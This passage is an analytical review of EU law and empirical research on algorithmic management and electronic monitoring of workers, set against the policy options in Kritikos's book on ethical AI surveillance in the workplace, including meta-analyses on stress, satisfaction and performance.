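Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Late governments risk fines, but a courier usually can't enforce a directive against a private company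 until national law contains it. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

### Parliament's request and the Commission's answer

Employees in ordinary offices and warehouses have no equivalent law. In its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), adopted on 17 December, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose one. According to Parliament's summary, the resolution passed by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions.

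The resolution borrows its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive: automated monitoring systems and automated decision-making systems, whether or not they use AI. Amazon's idle flag would almost certainly qualify. This is the nearest thing to option 33 in any EU text about ordinary employment. The annex to the resolution also asks that:

- employers consult workers' representatives before deploying or updating systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time
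- a human being always decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline
- employers explain any decision on the essentials of a job that software took or substantially influenced
- employers be barred from processing data on workers' emotional states, tracking them off duty or predicting whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union

Parliament also rejects consent as a legal ground for automated monitoring, which is simpler than redefining it, as option 13 proposes.

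Whether Parliament wants binding rules is less certain. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reports that members removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. Pape nonetheless writes that the resolution called for a directive. In the text, Parliament requests only "a proposal", but it cites treaty article 153(2)(b), under which the EU sets minimum standards by directive. Pape's reading is therefore defensible, though the majority evidently preferred not to call for a directive explicitly.

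The Commission's reply on 10 March 2026 was similarly vague. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), the Commission repeated its general commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, once it had consulted unions and employers. It also stressed the need to enforce existing law and to add "targeted complementary measures" only where necessary. A parliamentary source called this "real doublespeak".

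The likely vehicle is the Quality Jobs Act, a planned law on working conditions. In *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the European Commission lists algorithmic management among five priorities and promises a proposal by the end of the year. Aloisi and De Stefano report that the responsible vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. It was still unpublished on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission to demand a strong text, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the transposition deadline. At that pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would take effect in late 2031.

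### The case for and against another law

Employers' organisations doubt that the EU needs one. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents them in Brussels, thinks European jobs are generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine social dialogue. Lilliehöök's *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?* gives the Swedish employers' view that the Quality Jobs Act should simplify rules and respect national labour market models. This is a serious concern in Sweden, where collective agreements settle much of what other countries leave to legislation. In *Algorithmic Management Workplace*, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, urged members of Parliament to reject the report on algorithmic management outright.

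The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding law based on a "human in control" principle. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, ETUC argues from experience that non-legislative measures will not bring the change workers urgently need. Aloisi and De Stefano want a common set of minimum rights that covers every sector and technology and keeps employers responsible for the software they buy.

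De Micheli and colleagues compared a non-binding recommendation, amendments to existing labour directives, and a new law on algorithmic management. They found that a recommendation would leave protection uneven, while amending the directives could impose costs on companies that don't use algorithmic management software. They favoured a new law partly because a single set of rules would spare companies from adapting to different national ones, which is a reason employers might accept.

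Employers have reason to want to wait, because nobody yet knows how well the AI Act's employment rules work, and a second law could duplicate them. But waiting until 2028 would not bring rule-based timers within the Act or give workers a say before their employer introduces a system. A short law limited to those two gaps would answer much of the employers' objection about duplication, and it is roughly what the Commission seems to mean by targeted measures.

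### The options and later law

The table compares nine options with EU law as of early December 2026. A match does not show that the book influenced the law, especially because negotiators had agreed the main points of the AI Act before Emerald published the book.

| Option | Status | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation and collective agreements (1) | Partly enacted | Platform Work Directive, Article 13; AI Act, Article 26(7), requires only information |
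| Law on workplace monitoring (3) | Not enacted | Quality Jobs Act still unpublished on 1 December 2026 |
| Explanation and challenge (5) | Partly enacted | AI Act, Article 86, for explanation; Platform Work Directive, Article 11, for explanation and review |
| Right to disconnect (7) | Not enacted | Parliament asked for a directive in January 2021; the Commission has since consulted unions and employers |
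| Review clauses (10) | Partly enacted | AI Act, Article 112; no general clause in labour law |
| Moratorium on certain tools (26) | Partly enacted | AI Act, Article 5(1)(f), bans most emotion recognition at work |
| Human oversight (27) | Enacted, mostly not yet applicable | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2), from 2 December 2027; Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
| Monitoring as high-risk (32) | Partly enacted | AI Act, Annex III, point 4(b), from 2 December 2027; AI systems only |
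| Broad definition (33) | Partly enacted | Platform Work Directive, Article 2, for platform work only |

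## What reviewers said and what research on monitored workers shows

The four readers whose responses follow Kritikos's text are Georgios Terzis, Edward S. Dove, Patricia Leighton and an anonymous reviewer. Kritikos replies in a postscript. In his introduction to *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace*, Iphofen calls this format "a form of transparent peer review". Ordinarily, referees send their comments in private and the author revises the text before anyone else sees it. Here readers get the original text, the objections and the author's answer, and can decide for themselves who is right. Iphofen promised to publish both praise and criticism, and Kritikos was free to adjust his proposals in the postscript. (An anonymous contributor does make the review a little less transparent.)

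The responses take up two to four pages each and the postscript at most six. All are behind Emerald's paywall, so the criticisms and Kritikos's replies are not public. The free index to *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* lists some of the subjects on these pages, including the cost of compliance, the "Brussels effect" (the spread of EU rules to other parts of the world) and "policy intervention logic", which usually means the reasoning that links a measure to its intended result. The index doesn't show who raised a subject or whether they meant it as a criticism.

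Iphofen, whose reservations are publicly available, writes that there is "little that is 'optional'" about the options, because some depend on others. For example, a right of appeal (option 39) is of little use to a worker who can't get an explanation of the decision (option 5). A lawmaker who likes one proposal may therefore have to adopt several, which makes the programme more expensive and harder to pass than it looks when presented as 40 separate options.

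Second, Iphofen finds it easy to see how the EU could implement many of the options, but harder to see how a global version could develop when large corporations have workplaces in many countries. The Brussels effect is one possible answer, since a company may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two systems. But the effect would probably be weak for monitoring software, because a vendor can switch off a feature for French customers and leave it on for everyone else. Consultation duties would be even harder to extend abroad, because they require a union or works council to consult.

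No journal review of *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* or later work citing it is readily available, and Emerald's sales page for the book quotes no reviews. This doesn't indicate whether the book is good or bad.

### Does monitoring harm workers?

Kritikos's premise about stress and trust is a factual claim, so readers can check it without the paywalled chapters. He adds that, whatever the employer gains, the effect on honest employees "seems less positive".

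Psychologists have studied this question since the 1980s, and two teams have recently averaged the results of many studies in meta-analyses. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, narrowed 9,617 search results to 63 studies containing 70 separate samples. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. The figures below come from that early version, and the final version is *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023).

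Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. If an interval includes 0, the data are compatible with no average relationship.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17), 34 samples | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23), 21 samples |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04), 16 samples | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08), 11 samples |
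| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03), 32 samples | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12), 37 samples |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16), 11 samples | – |
| Feeling that privacy is invaded | – | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64), 4 samples |

Monitored workers are only slightly more stressed on average. If 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored workers were split into a more stressed half and a less stressed half, then with a correlation of 0.11, about 54 monitored and 46 unmonitored workers would be in the more stressed half. With a correlation of 0.19, it would be about 58 and 42. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects probably have severe consequences for people monitored for hours a day over many years. That is possible, but an average correlation can't show whether the stress builds up or people get used to being monitored.

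A bigger problem is that the stress finding comes entirely from field studies. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in real workplaces, but 0.00 in the laboratory.

Laboratory experiments are good at showing cause because researchers decide who is monitored. But the tasks can be trivial. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Nobody's salary depended on the result. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects of monitoring, which is reasonable because doing a simple task for five minutes is very different from working in a call centre for a year.

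However, some of the 0.16 could reflect the kind of job that employers monitor. Most of the field studies compared groups that already differed or asked workers how much monitoring they experienced. Simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor, and it may be stressful with or without the software. Employers also tend to introduce monitoring together with targets and performance pay. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that field studies may miss such features of the job. The evidence is consistent with Kritikos's claim about stress, but it doesn't establish how much of the stress the monitoring causes.

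Experiments in real workplaces would be the most useful evidence, but Siegel and colleagues found only three. In the most recent, by Gosnell and colleagues in 2020, airline captains cut their fuel consumption, especially when they had a set limit to meet. This is good evidence that measurement combined with a target can change how skilled people do their jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of monitoring alone. Fuel use is also much easier to measure than the quality of most office work.

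### Trust, performance and honest workers

The evidence on trust is indirect. The strongest result in the early version of Ravid and colleagues' analysis is that monitored people were clearly more likely to feel their privacy was being invaded, although this comes from only four samples. The same analysis found no reliable effect on workers' sense of fairness or their commitment to the organisation.

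Siegel and colleagues add that monitored workers reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as using the internet for private purposes or breaking the employer's rules. They suggest that workers read monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. This would support Kritikos, but employers may also install monitoring because they already have a problem with misconduct. All but one of the studies on this question took place outside the laboratory, so it is hard to separate the two explanations.

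Research on performance suggests that even the benefit to employers that Kritikos concedes is uncertain. Siegel and colleagues preregistered a prediction that monitoring would improve performance, as an earlier meta-analysis had found, but they found no relationship. One possible reason is that workers concentrate on whatever the system measures and neglect the rest. If an employer counts calls, for example, workers may handle more calls but give worse answers. Ravid and colleagues also found no reliable effect on performance as a whole, but they did find a small positive effect (0.11) on task performance, meaning how well people do their core tasks.

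Neither team separated honest from dishonest workers, so Kritikos's exact claim remains untested. Honest workers can also gain from some monitoring. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) lists greater safety among the possible benefits. A location tracker used only to find people after an accident, for example, would be hard to object to.

The effects also vary widely around the average. If they follow a bell curve, Siegel and colleagues' estimates of the spread between studies imply that in roughly a quarter of settings monitoring would be associated with no loss of job satisfaction, or even a gain. In his introduction, Iphofen repeats advice from the previous volume in the series not to treat surveillance as a uniform practice. This favours rules aimed at particular tools and uses over a general presumption against monitoring.

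### How well the evidence fits the book

Much of this research is about an older kind of workplace. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest from 1986. Forty were American and three were from Germany, the only current EU member in their list of countries. Most of the research took place in laboratories or call centres, and the average participant was under 29. Counting a typist's keystrokes in 1990 partly resembles scoring a warehouse worker by machine learning, but the typist's software did not also assign the next task or recommend dismissal. The meta-analyses offer little direct evidence on algorithmic management, which is half of Kritikos's subject.

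Figures on how common monitoring is are just as out of date. The latest representative survey that Siegel and colleagues could cite in 2022 was a 2007 survey by the American Management Association, in which about half of the US companies surveyed monitored staff electronically. It counted companies rather than workers, and it does not show how common monitoring is in Europe today. Iphofen writes that over the previous ten years monitoring spread from blue-collar workers to senior staff and people working from home, but he gives no numbers.

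### Do the book's remedies help?

Several options would make employers more open about monitoring, chiefly option 6 on transparency. Ravid and colleagues conclude that organisations that monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect better attitudes from their workers. Some of the studies they pooled compared people under different kinds of monitoring, with no unmonitored group, which is the right comparison for a lawmaker who doesn't intend to ban monitoring.

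Better attitudes do not necessarily mean less stress. Ravid and colleagues write that people tend to find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics. Their comparison of monitored and unmonitored people covers the monitoring's purpose, what it targets and whether it is continuous. It does not cover transparency, because they saw no sound way to decide which studies counted as high or low. The result for purpose is less uniform than they suggest. They describe the link with stress as significant in every category, but their interval for safety and administrative monitoring (−0.04 to 0.37) includes zero.

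Giving a reason for monitoring seems to matter for performance. Ravid and colleagues found no gain in task performance when employers or experimenters gave no rationale (−0.05). When the purpose was safety or administration, the correlation was 0.20. This supports the mandatory DPIA in option 12, which would make employers write down what the monitoring is for. But the argument shouldn't carry much weight, because Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference in satisfaction or stress between unexplained monitoring and monitoring for performance.

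Siegel and colleagues examined feedback, which could be considered a form of transparency because it shows workers their own results. Monitoring with feedback was associated with much more stress (0.27) than monitoring without it (−0.02). This difference doesn't establish that workers are better off not knowing their scores, because all eleven samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. The comparison therefore largely repeats the earlier one between laboratory and field.

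Siegel and colleagues also describe research in which supervisors complained that monitoring reduced their own autonomy, because they had to meet performance indicators even when doing so had bad side effects. This is a problem for human oversight (option 27), because a manager whose bonus depends on the team's score has a reason not to overrule the software, even with the legal authority to do so.

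The evidence is thinnest for worker involvement, the remedy Kritikos puts first. Siegel and colleagues did not test it. Ravid and colleagues have a category for how much control individuals have over the method and timing of their own monitoring, but this is closer to Moore's opt-out than to a negotiation with a union. Neither team has a category for collective agreements or works councils. Moore's interviews don't provide the missing evidence, because they include no properly consulted workers to compare with the rest.

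Most EU governments are late in adopting the Platform Work Directive, which may soon make a better test possible. Researchers could survey couriers in countries that have the directive's new consultation rights and in countries that don't yet, then repeat the survey as each law takes effect. If stress fell in the same order as countries introduced the rights, that would be much better evidence for option 1 than anything available when Kritikos wrote it.
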